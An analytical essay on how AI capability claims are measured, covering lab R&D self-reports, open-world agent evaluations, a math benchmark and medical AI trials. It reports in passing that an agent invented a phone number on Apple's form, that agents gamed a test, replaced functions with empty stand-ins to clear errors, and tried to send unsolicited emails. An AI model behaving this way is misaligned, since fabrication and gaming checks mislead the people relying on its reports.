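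Anthropic used its own models to rate the work from Slack messages and other internal records. The models rated more than 90% of the work at level 3 or above and 26% above level 3, which leaves about 64% at level 3. If one in ten level-3 tasks had been wrongly rated higher, about 7 of the 26 percentage points would be errors. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of having AI evaluate AI's work and the lack of a standard method. Another laboratory could apply the same scale to its own work, but nobody outside Anthropic can rate the same records again to check the 26% figure.

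The November 2026 edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded at 79% of jobs monitoring training runs, but at 35% of jobs launching them and 25% of jobs writing code for the systems that run finished models.

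Researchers chose which tasks to delegate, so the rise has the same weakness as the office log. If they delegated only monitoring and the last kind of coding, raising the share of monitoring from a quarter to a half would lift the success rate from 38.5% to 52% without any change in the agents. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that changes in delegation may explain part of the improvement. Changes in delegation could also hold the success rate down. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an earlier report from September, found that researchers were delegating longer and higher-level tasks over time, which would tend to have that effect.

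According to the September report, OpenAI produced its first set of success rates by having an AI classifier judge whether each task had succeeded and leaving out uncertain cases. If a classifier found 46 successes, 54 failures and 30 uncertain cases, the published rate would be 46%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 35% to 58%.

The September data also counted tasks as successful when people had helped, and people had intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. According to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the November report describes agents as completing tasks "on their own" and uses an updated method. The two reports' figures are therefore not comparable enough to join into one trend.

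Naam, a critic of forecasts that AI will soon do months of work unaided, emphasises a stricter standard. By his calculation, agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. His OpenAI figure includes his own correction for ambiguous or impossible requests, so it is an estimate too. That figure is compatible with the 46%, because an agent can finish many three-hour tasks and still be unreliable on much shorter ones. The 80% standard is more relevant than the 46% unless a researcher can easily check the work and discard failures.

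OpenAI also asked researchers a hypothetical question about what they would give up to keep their agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's staff or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. In polls at Anthropic, employees estimated that the newest model made them up to 12 times as fast. METR called these answers very weak evidence, partly because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

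METR saw those polls during an unusually thorough outside review. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR examined internal data and interviewed staff from August to October 2026. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic then removed from the published report most of the evidence METR had found most useful. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes the work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up. Readers now have an outside assessment as well as Anthropic's own, but they have to rely on METR's judgement because they can't see much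 of the evidence behind it.

A laboratory could allow a narrower check without revealing much of its research. For example, an outside group could draw 200 tasks at random from OpenAI's log and have two engineers judge each result without seeing the classifier's label. That would estimate a success rate near 46% to within about 7 points. The group could also run the agents on a sample of tasks that researchers had kept for themselves, to find out how much of the 46% comes from which tasks researchers chose to give the agents.

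## Single long tasks carried out in the real world

Two engineers could judge 200 short tasks from a laboratory's log, but they could hardly check 200 projects that had each taken an agent two weeks. For projects that long, researchers usually run one or a few attempts and read the record closely. An open-world evaluation of this kind can show that an AI system can do something under stated conditions, but not how often it would succeed again. Readers can learn how much the work cost and how much people helped only if the researchers report both.

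### What one success proves

Suppose an agent completes a task in its only attempt. If its true success rate is *p*, the chance of that result is also *p*. A rate below 5% would produce the success less than 5% of the time, so we can say with one-sided 95% confidence that the true rate is above 5%. It could be 6% or 99%. If an agent succeeds in all *n* of its attempts, the lower limit is

0.05^(1/n)

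| Successes without a failure | True success rate is at least |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 22% |
| 3 | 37% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |

Showing that the success rate is above 90% would take 29 successes in a row. Kapoor and colleagues spent roughly $1,000 on publishing one phone app, so 29 such attempts would cost about $29,000.

Even the 5% limit holds only if the team would have reported a failure. If it made 20 attempts and announced only that one had worked, the true success rate could be as low as 0.3% (1 − 0.95^(1/20)).

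Human help can also determine whether an agent succeeds. In one project that Kapoor and colleagues survey, two agents tried to train a neural network to work as a general-purpose computer. Both failed when they worked alone, producing solutions that gamed the test, but Claude Code succeeded when a person guided it.

### An agent publishes an iPhone app

Kapoor and colleagues started the CRUX project to run open-world evaluations regularly. In the first, they asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. They were more interested in whether the agent could handle certificates, screenshots, a privacy policy, Apple's forms and review, and the other non-coding work than in the code itself.

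The agent was Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold. It had a virtual Mac, plus email, code-hosting and Apple developer accounts. In about 45 minutes, it built a breathing-exercise app, published a privacy policy, filled in the forms and submitted the app. Apple approved it ten days later.

People intervened five times. Four had nothing to do with the agent's ability: one followed a scaffold crash, and three were steps that Apple's rules or the researchers' safeguards reserved for a person, such as approving a two-factor login. The fifth was the agent's fault, because it had lost track of login details the researchers had given it. After asking for help, it found a stored key and carried on.

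The run cost about $1,000, including $25 to build and submit the app. The rest went to checking whether Apple had replied, because the researchers had set the agent to check every 5 minutes instead of the scaffold's usual 30. Partway through the wait, the agent started delegating the checks to subagents and keeping shorter notes without being prompted, which cut the cost from $35 an hour to $3. Ten days at the higher rate would have cost $8,400.

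The cost per app therefore depends on the purpose. Someone who repeated the whole experiment would pay about $1,000, plus $50 and eight hours of work to set it up. A spammer would need to set it up only once and wouldn't have to check for replies every few minutes, so submitting a hundred apps might cost about $2,500, or $25 each. The researchers warned Apple about this four weeks before publishing.

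Apple approved the app, but a pass-or-fail score would have left out several problems. The logs show that when Apple's form asked for a phone number, the agent made one up, although it had asked for help with the login details. The researchers had told the agent that they would count avoidable requests for help, and they think this may have encouraged it to invent the number. The app also has a sound switch that does nothing, and its App Store screenshot has obvious formatting errors. Because Apple's reviewers raised no objections, the experiment doesn't show how the agent would have responded to a rejection.

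### How to run an open-world evaluation

Kapoor and colleagues make six recommendations. In roughly the order an evaluator would need them, they are:

1. **Define the ability under test,** and say what would follow from a success. The App Store run tested whether an agent could get through Apple's process, not whether it could write good software.
2. **Do dry runs.** They reveal faults in the setup that would otherwise look like failures of the agent. The App Store team did two, stopping short of submission so as not to burden Apple's reviewers.
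3. **Record every intervention.** People may clear obstacles that are unrelated to the ability under test, but they should write down when, why and how they did it. This takes judgement. The team counted the scaffold's crash as a fault in the infrastructure, and said so.
4. **Monitor the run as it happens,** for example with a second model that flags unusual actions. Nobody noticed the invented phone number until after the run. In another project, agents tried to send hundreds of unsolicited emails.
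5. **Read the logs and publish them.** A long run can produce hundreds of millions of tokens, so one team will probably miss something.
6. **Report the cost,** preferably with results at several budgets, so that readers can judge whether more money would have helped.

Published logs let other people check the analysis, but they don't make the run repeatable. For example, an agent that tries the same task a year later may find an account of the first attempt online.

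### A compiler and a port

Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler, a program that turns C source code into something a computer can run, over two weeks in early 2026. They had no internet access, and the run cost just under $20,000. The compiler has 100,000 lines of code, can build the core of the Linux operating system for three types of processor, and passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites. A clear definition of the ability being tested might have prevented much of the argument about this compiler.

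Enthusiasts saw the compiler as months of expert engineering done in days. Willison (2026) reports in *The Claude C Compiler* that Chris Lattner, who created several widely used compilers and programming languages, reviewed the code and was generally impressed. Critics compared the compiler with what a competent specialist would produce. The first complaint on the project's public issue tracker is titled "Hello world does not compile", referring to the short program that beginners write first.

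Carlini lists serious faults himself. The compiler produces less efficient programs than GCC, the standard free compiler, even with all of GCC's optimisations turned off. It also relies on GCC for one stage of starting Linux on one type of processor. Near the end, new features and repairs often broke things that had worked, and he couldn't fix several of the faults despite trying hard. The project is good evidence that agents could write a compiler able to build large programs, but no evidence that they could write a replacement for GCC.

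The agents wrote the code without supervision, but Carlini put most of his effort into the tests and feedback that guided them. When all 16 agents got stuck on the same fault while compiling Linux, he wrote a test that compiled most of the files with GCC and the rest with the new compiler, so that each agent could look for faults in different files. This works only if a correct compiler already exists, which a team inventing a new programming language wouldn't have.

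The second project started with a working program, Bun, a tool for running JavaScript that gets more than 22 million downloads a month. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes translating its 535,496 lines from the programming language Zig into Rust, which prevents many memory errors. Sumner created Bun and now works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025.

| | C compiler | Port of Bun |
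|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A description of the goal | A complete working program |
| Model | Claude Opus 4.6 | Mostly a pre-release Claude Fable 5 |
| Time | Two weeks | 11 days |
| Cost of running the model | Just under $20,000 | About $165,000 |
| Main human work | Building tests and feedback | Planning the translation and supervising closely |
| Main check | Test suites and comparison with GCC | Bun's own tests, which make over a million checks |
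| Result | Builds many large programs, but can't replace a standard compiler | In use, with 19 known new faults, all since fixed |

One engineer, Sumner, supervised the port, but he had written the original program and knew what could go wrong. He spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude and tried them on 3 of the 1,448 files before starting the rest. Two other copies of Claude reviewed each piece of code. At one point, the agents dealt with errors by replacing functions with empty stand-ins. Sumner told the reviewing copies to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the problem stopped within hours.

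Willison (2026) provides some outside evidence that the new version is in use. He searched his copy of Claude Code, which runs on Bun, and found the names of 563 Rust source files. This confirms that Anthropic released the port to users, but not that it works well. The count of 19 faults comes from Sumner's own team and includes only those found so far.

The port was clearly the more successful project by the standards of everyday use. But it also had a newer model, eight times the budget, an original to copy and a supervisor who knew the code, and two projects aren't enough to show which of these mattered most. The tests were probably important. Kapoor and colleagues describe a similar project in which an engineer used Claude to reimplement Next.js, a popular framework for building websites, for about $1,100. Programmers who examined the result gave much of the credit to existing tests and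 tools, and they also found security weaknesses.

Sumner estimates that the port would have taken three engineers a year by hand. He says the team would never have done it that way and would have kept fixing faults one at a time, so the port was what METR calls a "Cadillac task" and didn't save Anthropic a year of three engineers' salaries.

### Research questions without a test suite

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested an agent on work that no program can score. They gave it the central question of a paper that was not yet public and asked the paper's authors to grade its answer as they would a conference submission. They call this a *shadow evaluation*. The agent can't look up the findings, and the graders have spent months on the same question.

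The two papers were submissions to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about detecting when a model that works with tables of data is given data unlike what it was built for. For each question, Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for its own running costs, and extra computing power for experiments.

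The agents did all the engineering. They searched the literature, repaired failing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. The authors scored the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. They found the choice of data and experiments poorly justified, the conclusions unsupported and the writing hard to follow.

Part of the explanation is in the logs. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after 5. Both agents abandoned their most ambitious ideas within ten hours based on small tests, then presented the negative results as findings. They could ask another copy of the model to review their drafts. It never accepted one, and it pointed out many of the faults that the human experts later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the study. Each finished with more than half its budget for running the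 model unspent.

Kirgis and colleagues intervened three times, to fix a fault in the scaffold, allow an extra day and ask for a clearer rewrite. The papers were poor even with this help, which makes the failures more convincing, though the same help would have made a success harder to interpret.

Two failures in two attempts are compatible with a success rate as high as 78% (1 − 0.05^(1/2)). The same mistakes appeared in both runs, and again when GPT-5.6 Sol attempted one of the questions in a different scaffold, which is stronger evidence than the failure count. The graders knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues published the agent's paper and logs for one of the two questions, so other specialists can check whether the graders were too harsh.

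Before the runs, twelve of the project's collaborators gave a median 30% chance that the authors would at least weakly accept a paper. Nearly all of those who described how the agents might fail expected them to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix, but this didn't happen. Two runs were therefore enough to show that the experts had been too pessimistic about the engineering.

The results are compatible with Anthropic's study in which agents outscored human safety researchers, because those agents could use a benchmark to check whether each method worked. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much of AI development is open-ended research and how much is improving a known score.

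### Who gets the credit, and what counts as one success

Authors who grade an agent's answer to their own question know exactly what they told it, but for most announced discoveries, outsiders don't know what information the model was given. Suppose a company announces that its model helped discover a new enzyme, and a research group replies that it had already studied the enzyme for years and had shared its findings with the model.

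Both accounts could be true, because "helped discover" covers anything from suggesting the central idea to checking a calculation. To settle the question, an outsider would need dated records of what the group told the model and what the model added. It would also be useful to test whether the same model reaches the same result when given only what was public beforehand.

Mathematics has the advantage that a program called Lean can check a proof written in its formal language. But SiliconANGLE (2026), reporting on ten results that OpenAI announced in August 2026, points out that a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem and judge whether the result matters.

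Even the number of solved problems can depend on how they are counted. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, discuss an earlier project that searched for proofs of 353 formal statements based on problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The project settled nine statements, which came from seven problems because some problems had several parts or versions. Only four of the seven problems were unambiguously solved.

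Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Terence Tao on AI in mathematics: "Successes are announced and failures are not." Companies also often leave out how many attempts they made, what these cost, how much mathematicians helped and how much of the solution was already in the literature. Their benchmark is meant to fill most of those gaps. Bloom, who runs a catalogue of Erdős's problems, chose the most interesting and difficult ones that were still open in August 2026. These problems became 68 formal statements, and a model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean.

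Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that five models had one attempt at each problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 and the other models solved none. Epoch AI then made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and varied setups, and the total rose to 5:

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
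| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra solved problems 74 and 126 every time, always for less than $300, so its score of 2 was probably not due to luck. Every solution to the other three problems cost more than $300, which suggests that the larger budgets raised the total more than repeated tries did.

Epoch AI's attempts cost over $220,000 altogether, or about $44,000 for each of the five important open problems that AI solved. That total includes 172 failed attempts on the problems that remained unsolved. A company that published only the cheapest success on each problem could claim that AI had solved the five for about $1,600 in total.

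Some failures may reflect the difficulty of writing proofs in Lean more than the difficulty of the mathematics. An AI proof of a famous Erdős geometry problem took 18 pages in ordinary language but 1.2 million lines in Lean, so a model might find a good argument but reach its spending limit before it finishes the Lean version.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 problems had been solved by 29 October 2026. Many of the solutions came from over 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month. One model solved 2 problems in a single attempt with $300 per problem, and 5 with more money and more tries. The 17 includes anyone's solution, by a person or an AI, at any cost, so the rise from 2 to 17 does not show two months of improvement in one system.

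### Publishing mainly successes

Suppose AI succeeds in a share *s* of ambitious projects, and teams publish a share *a* of the successes and a share *b* of the failures. The success rate among published projects is then

as / (as + b(1 − s))

If the true success rate is 20%, and teams publish 90% of their successes but only 10% of their failures, then 69% of published projects will be successes, and reading more announcements won't correct this bias.

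Scientific papers written by AI have the same problem, because they are cheap to produce and a developer can submit many of them. Kirgis and colleagues cite an experiment in which NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers. The results suggested that a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A developer who submits enough weak papers will therefore probably get one accepted. By contrast, the developers of an earlier system, AI Scientist-v2, submitted three papers to a workshop, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. That result is modest, but readers can interpret it because they know how many papers the developers submitted.

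The main argument for publishing best cases is that they give early warning. Kapoor and colleagues argue that what agents can do today only under favourable conditions may soon be common, and that governments and companies need time to prepare. Carlini chose the compiler for a similar reason, to test "what LLMs can just barely achieve today". Earlier Claude Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real program, and Opus 4.6 produced one that could build Linux. An average over easier tasks might have hidden that change.

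This is a good reason to look for best cases, but not to hide the failures. How much the failures matter depends on the decision. Apple should prepare for spam once it knows that an agent can get an app approved at all. Even if only one submission in ten succeeded, each approved app would cost a spammer about $250. A company that wants an agent to release its own apps would also need to know about the nine failed submissions.

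Teams can give early warning without distorting the record if they announce each task before starting it and publish the result whatever happens. They should also report how many attempts they made, including pilot runs. The CRUX researchers reported both the App Store success and the two rejections. Epoch AI labels its extra Erdős solutions as separate from the benchmark score and reports the failed attempts, so readers can use the solutions as early warning without mistaking them for a success rate.

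## Medicine: from exam questions to clinics

Medical researchers normally register a trial publicly before it starts, which makes a failure harder to hide. They have tested language models in settings ranging from exams to working clinics, and the conclusion changes as the tests move closer to clinical practice.

AI's medical abilities were first tested with exams. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) report in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* that language models now get nearly perfect scores on medical licensing exams. But an exam question supplies the relevant facts and a choice of answers, while a doctor has to work out what to ask and what to look for.

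### Written cases and emergency patients

*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) begins with five experiments on written cases. OpenAI's o1-preview listed the correct diagnosis for 78.3% of 143 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Some of these cases could have been in its training data. The model scored 79.8% on cases published before that data ended and 73.5% on later ones, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

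On another six cases, which had never been public, o1-preview's median score was 97% and the older GPT-4's was 92%. Doctors scored 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. GPT-4 did well alone but barely improved the scores of doctors who used it. With only six cases, o1-preview's lead over the doctors was not statistically significant.

The sixth experiment used real patients from the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, and o1, the full version of the model. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024), in *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, an earlier version of the paper, describe the procedure:

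1. They picked 80 patients at random from those the hospital had admitted to a general medical ward or intensive care during two weeks. The final results cover 76 of them.
2. They copied the text in each patient's record at three points: when a nurse first assessed the patient (triage), after the emergency doctor's examination, and on admission.
3. Two senior internal-medicine physicians, o1 and GPT-4o each produced a list of up to five possible diagnoses from that text.
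4. A language model put all the lists into the same format, and two other physicians scored them without knowing who had written which. The same two had worked out each patient's final diagnosis from the whole record, including follow-up visits.

The table gives the share of patients for whom the list contained the exact diagnosis or a very close one:

| Point | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
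| Triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| After the emergency doctor's examination | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

At triage, o1 was right about 51 patients and the better physician about 42. By admission, the counts were 62 and 60. Brodeur and colleagues report statistically significant differences only at the first two points of comparison.

The comparison is fair in that both sides had the same text, but the two physicians specialize in internal medicine, not emergency medicine, and never met the patients. At the later two points, they and the model also read the treating doctors' notes, including those doctors' reasoning. The 81.6% at admission therefore partly reflects diagnoses the treating doctors had already made.

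The blinding worked for most of the lists. One grader answered "can't tell" for 83.6% of them and correctly identified the source of 15.2%. If both figures are shares of all the lists, that grader was right more than nine times out of ten when they guessed. The other grader rarely guessed, and was right only slightly more often than chance.

The study covers only text. A doctor at the bedside can also see how distressed a patient is and look at the scans, and Brodeur and colleagues cite evidence that models are weaker with this kind of information. OpenAI released the model tested, o1, in December 2024, almost 17 months before the paper appeared, so a current model might well do better on the same records.

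The press release said that AI had outperformed doctors in "emergency room decisions". In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI at the University of Surrey, calls this too optimistic, because the model gave second opinions on diagnosis and did not make decisions in real time or manage patients. Brodeur and colleagues largely agree. They call the experiment a proof of concept and point out that emergency doctors often have to decide how urgently to treat someone and where to send them, rather than exactly what is wrong. The sample includes only patients the hospital admitted, so it can't show whether o1 would recognise those who could safely go home.

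### Members of the public with a chatbot

Doctors write medical records for other doctors. Patients have to describe their symptoms themselves, often without knowing which ones matter.

Bean and colleagues tested 1,298 UK adults to see how much difference this makes. Each participant read a scenario about an illness at home, then said which health service they needed, from self-care to an ambulance, and which medical conditions they thought were relevant. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they normally would, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted website. Three doctors had agreed on the right service for each of the ten scenarios, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

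When the models received the full scenario and answered alone, they named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right service in 56.3%. Participants using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right service in less than 44.2%. They were no better than the control group at choosing a service and worse at naming conditions. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high, so if a third of the chatbot users named one, about 47% of the control group did.

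The conversations show where the information was lost:

| Stage | Cases with at least one relevant condition |
|---|---|
| The model reads the whole scenario and answers | 91% to 99%, depending on the model |
| The model mentions one while talking to a participant | 66% to 73% |
| The participant includes one in the final answer | Less than 34.5% |

About 26 percentage points were lost before the model made any suggestion. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that in 16 the participant's first message left out important details. In 7 of those 16, the participant mentioned more symptoms later. The models made mistakes too. Two participants described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

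Accuracy fell by at least another 34 points between the conversation and the final answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were correct. Participants' final answers were correct 38.7% of the time, only slightly more often than if they had picked from the model's suggestions at random.

The 94.9% figure may somewhat overstate the models' accuracy. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it was on the doctors' list, so a model that wrote a long answer had more chances to be correct than a participant, who named 1.33 conditions on average. But that can't explain why the chatbot users did worse than the control group.

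Neither of two tests without human participants would have predicted these results. Models sometimes scored above 80% on licensing-exam questions about the same conditions when their users scored below 20% on the scenarios. Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with a language model playing a patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, but they did well on different scenarios than people did.

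The participants earned £2.25 and were imagining an illness. Someone with a real headache would know more about it than a scenario can convey and have more reason to read the advice carefully, but might also be frightened. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. Bean and colleagues say developers should test later models with real users before offering them to patients, but don't claim that these models would fail in the same way.

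### A safety net in Kenyan clinics

If a model checks people's work automatically, its help doesn't depend on what they ask. Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, built a tool called AI Consult that works this way. Clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship, provide most of the care there. As they fill in a patient's electronic record, GPT-4o looks for mistakes in the background, but they still make every decision. A green mark means no concerns, a yellow one means there is advice to read, and a red alert requires the clinician to acknowledge a serious problem before continuing.

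*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied the introduction of an AI decision support tool at 15 Penda clinics from January to April 2025. Penda randomly gave the tool to half of the clinicians at each clinic, and the analysis included 57 clinicians with it and 49 without it. The paper reports a total of 39,849 patient visits, but the visits in its two groups add up to 39,579.

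Independent physicians rated the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. Korom and colleagues report the relative reduction in errors and the *number needed to treat*, which here is the number of visits with the tool that it takes to prevent one error. The error rates follow from these:

error rate without the tool = (1 / number needed to treat) / relative reduction

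For diagnosis, that is (1 / 18.1) / 0.16, or about 35%. The same calculation gives the other rates for March and April, after clinicians had had a month to get used to the tool:

| Type of error | Without AI Consult | With AI Consult | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 28% | 19% | 32% |
| Ordering tests | 35% | 31% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% |

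At first, clinicians hardly acted on the tool's alerts. Penda tracked the share of visits that ended with a red alert unresolved. For clinicians without the tool, the software recorded the alerts they would have seen. The share started at 35% to 40% in both groups. Some alerts arrived too late to be useful because the system slowed down when many clinicians used it at once.

Penda made the tool faster, appointed a colleague at each clinic to promote it, coached clinicians individually and told them how they compared with their peers. The share of visits with unresolved alerts then fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among those without it. In the first month, before most of these changes, the reductions in diagnosis and treatment errors had been only 6.4% and 4.3%, and either could have been due to chance.

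Clinicians with the tool also began to make fewer of the mistakes that trigger an alert. The share of their visits with an initial red alert fell from 45% to 35%, so they seem to have learned from it. But the coaching and peer comparison, which had no equivalent in the control group, could also have made them more careful. The study therefore measures the combined effect of AI Consult and a campaign to make people use it.

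The physicians rated written records, not the care itself. If a clinician asks about allergies but writes down the answer only when the software prompts them to, the software would appear to have prevented an error even though the clinician asked the same question. This may partly explain why errors in history-taking fell the most. The physicians also often disagreed about whether a record contained an error, and their agreement was only about a quarter of the way from chance to perfect. Random disagreement would tend to hide an effect of the tool rather than create one.

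The estimated reduction in treatment errors was 21.5% when GPT-4.1 graded the records, compared with 12.7% when physicians did. The estimates differed even though GPT-4.1's ratings of patients' histories agreed with individual physicians' ratings at least as well as the physicians' ratings agreed with each other. The model may have favoured records that another OpenAI model had helped to improve. OpenAI also funded the study, chose the physician raters and took part in the analysis, so an independent trial was especially valuable.

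When Penda called patients eight days later, 3.8% of those whose clinicians had the tool said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. The difference was not statistically significant, and only about 38% of patients answered.

### Whether patients did better

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, tested the same tool in a trial designed to measure its effect on patients' health. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without it, enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025, and followed each patient for 14 days. The main outcome was *treatment failure*, meaning that a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed emergency or more advanced care, or suffered harm such as a missed diagnosis. A panel of physicians judged each case without knowing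 whether the clinician had the tool.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with AI Consult (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, Agweyu and colleagues estimate that the tool reduced the odds of failure by 23%. The range around that estimate runs from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase, so the effect is not statistically significant.

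The raw figures slightly favour working without the tool, while the adjusted ones favour using it, probably because patients were unevenly spread across the clinics. One clinic, Zimmerman, supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group but only 9% of the control group. If the tool had no effect, and treatment failed for 4% of patients at Zimmerman and 1.5% everywhere else, the AI group would still have a failure rate of 2.1%, compared with 1.7% for the control group.

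Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a fall in the failure rate from 2% to 1%. Few treatments in primary care would halve the number of failures, since most patients recover anyway. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 2.0% to 1.7%, the researchers would have needed roughly 95,000 patients, using their own allowance for each clinician seeing many patients. The trial makes a large benefit unlikely, but it can't rule out a small one. Even three fewer failures per 1,000 patients could be worthwhile, because running the model cost about 4 cents per patient.

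As in the earlier study, the tool improved the records. In a sample of 2,000 visits, clinicians with AI Consult had about 1.7 times the odds of a better rating for their diagnosis and treatment plan. The difference between these results and the main one could mean that better records do little for patients over 14 days, or that the trial was too small to detect their effect.

Clinicians often didn't fully follow the tool's advice, which probably also limited its effect. The panel reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice linked to red alerts and rated 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases and partly in 57.3%, and the panel thought their choice was unjustified in 71.6%. The chatbot users in the UK also left good advice unused. The trial offered no extra incentives to use the tool, whereas Penda's earlier rollout had relied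 on coaching.

The control group may have been unusually good as well. The earlier study, in the same network, ended four days before this trial began. If Penda's clinicians were newly assigned to groups for this trial, many in the control group had just spent eleven weeks using the tool and may have kept the habits they learned from it. This would make the measured effect smaller than the effect on clinicians who had never used the tool.

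### A chatbot that interviews patients

In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 patients of a Boston primary care clinic dealt with an AI directly, which the Kenyan patients never did. Up to five days before an urgent appointment, they had a text conversation with AMIE, a Google system that asks about symptoms and suggests possible diagnoses. Their doctors could read the conversation and a summary before the appointment.

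A physician watched each of the 100 conversations live and could stop it if the patient was in distress or at risk of harm, but never needed to. We can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate of conversations that need stopping is below about 3%. That is reassuring for a small study, but a service that talked to 100,000 patients a year could still have up to 3,000 of them. AMIE could also have made mistakes without being stopped, because the physician spoke to each patient afterwards and corrected any errors.

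The final diagnosis, taken from patients' records eight weeks later, was on AMIE's list of possible diagnoses in 90% of cases and among its top three in 75%. Three clinicians rated the diagnoses and treatment plans without knowing whether they came from AMIE or the patient's doctor. They found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or the safety of the plans, but rated the doctors' plans more practical and cost-effective.

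The doctors had AMIE's list of diagnoses before they saw the patient, so these ratings can't show how well the doctors would have done without it. The list may also have influenced the final diagnosis in the record, which would make the 90% too high. On the other hand, the doctors could examine the patient or order tests, and AMIE could do neither. A trial that randomly assigned patients to talk to AMIE or go straight to their appointment would avoid the first two problems.

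The patients were also easier cases than average. Each had a single complaint that clinic staff had already judged not to be an emergency, and each spoke English and could use a computer. The study excluded pregnancy and mental health problems. Its results support a larger trial with similar patients, but they don't support letting AMIE replace clinic staff in deciding who needs emergency care.

### What other professions lack

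| Question | Compared with | Result | What it justifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the model know medicine? | An exam's pass mark | Nearly perfect scores | Testing it on harder and more realistic work |
| Can it diagnose from a real record? | Two physicians reading the same text | 67.1% at triage, against 55.3% and 50.0% | Trying it as a second opinion, with a doctor in charge |
| Does it help the public judge symptoms? | People using their usual sources | Worse at naming conditions, no better at choosing a service | Testing chatbots with real users before offering them to patients |
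| Do clinicians make fewer errors with it? | Colleagues without it | Treatment errors fell from 57% to 49% | Using it to improve recorded care, with coaching |
| Do patients get better? | Patients of clinicians without it | No significant difference | Ruling out a large benefit, but not a small one |
| Can it interview real patients? | The patients' doctors, who could read its output | No stops in 100 conversations, similar diagnoses, less practical plans | A larger randomised trial with supervision |

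Few studies in other professions are comparable to those in the last four rows. Software comes closest, since METR has randomly assigned access to AI, and Demirer and colleagues traced the effects of extra code as far as the use of new apps. But neither study randomly gave AI to some development teams and compared how well the teams' software served its users.

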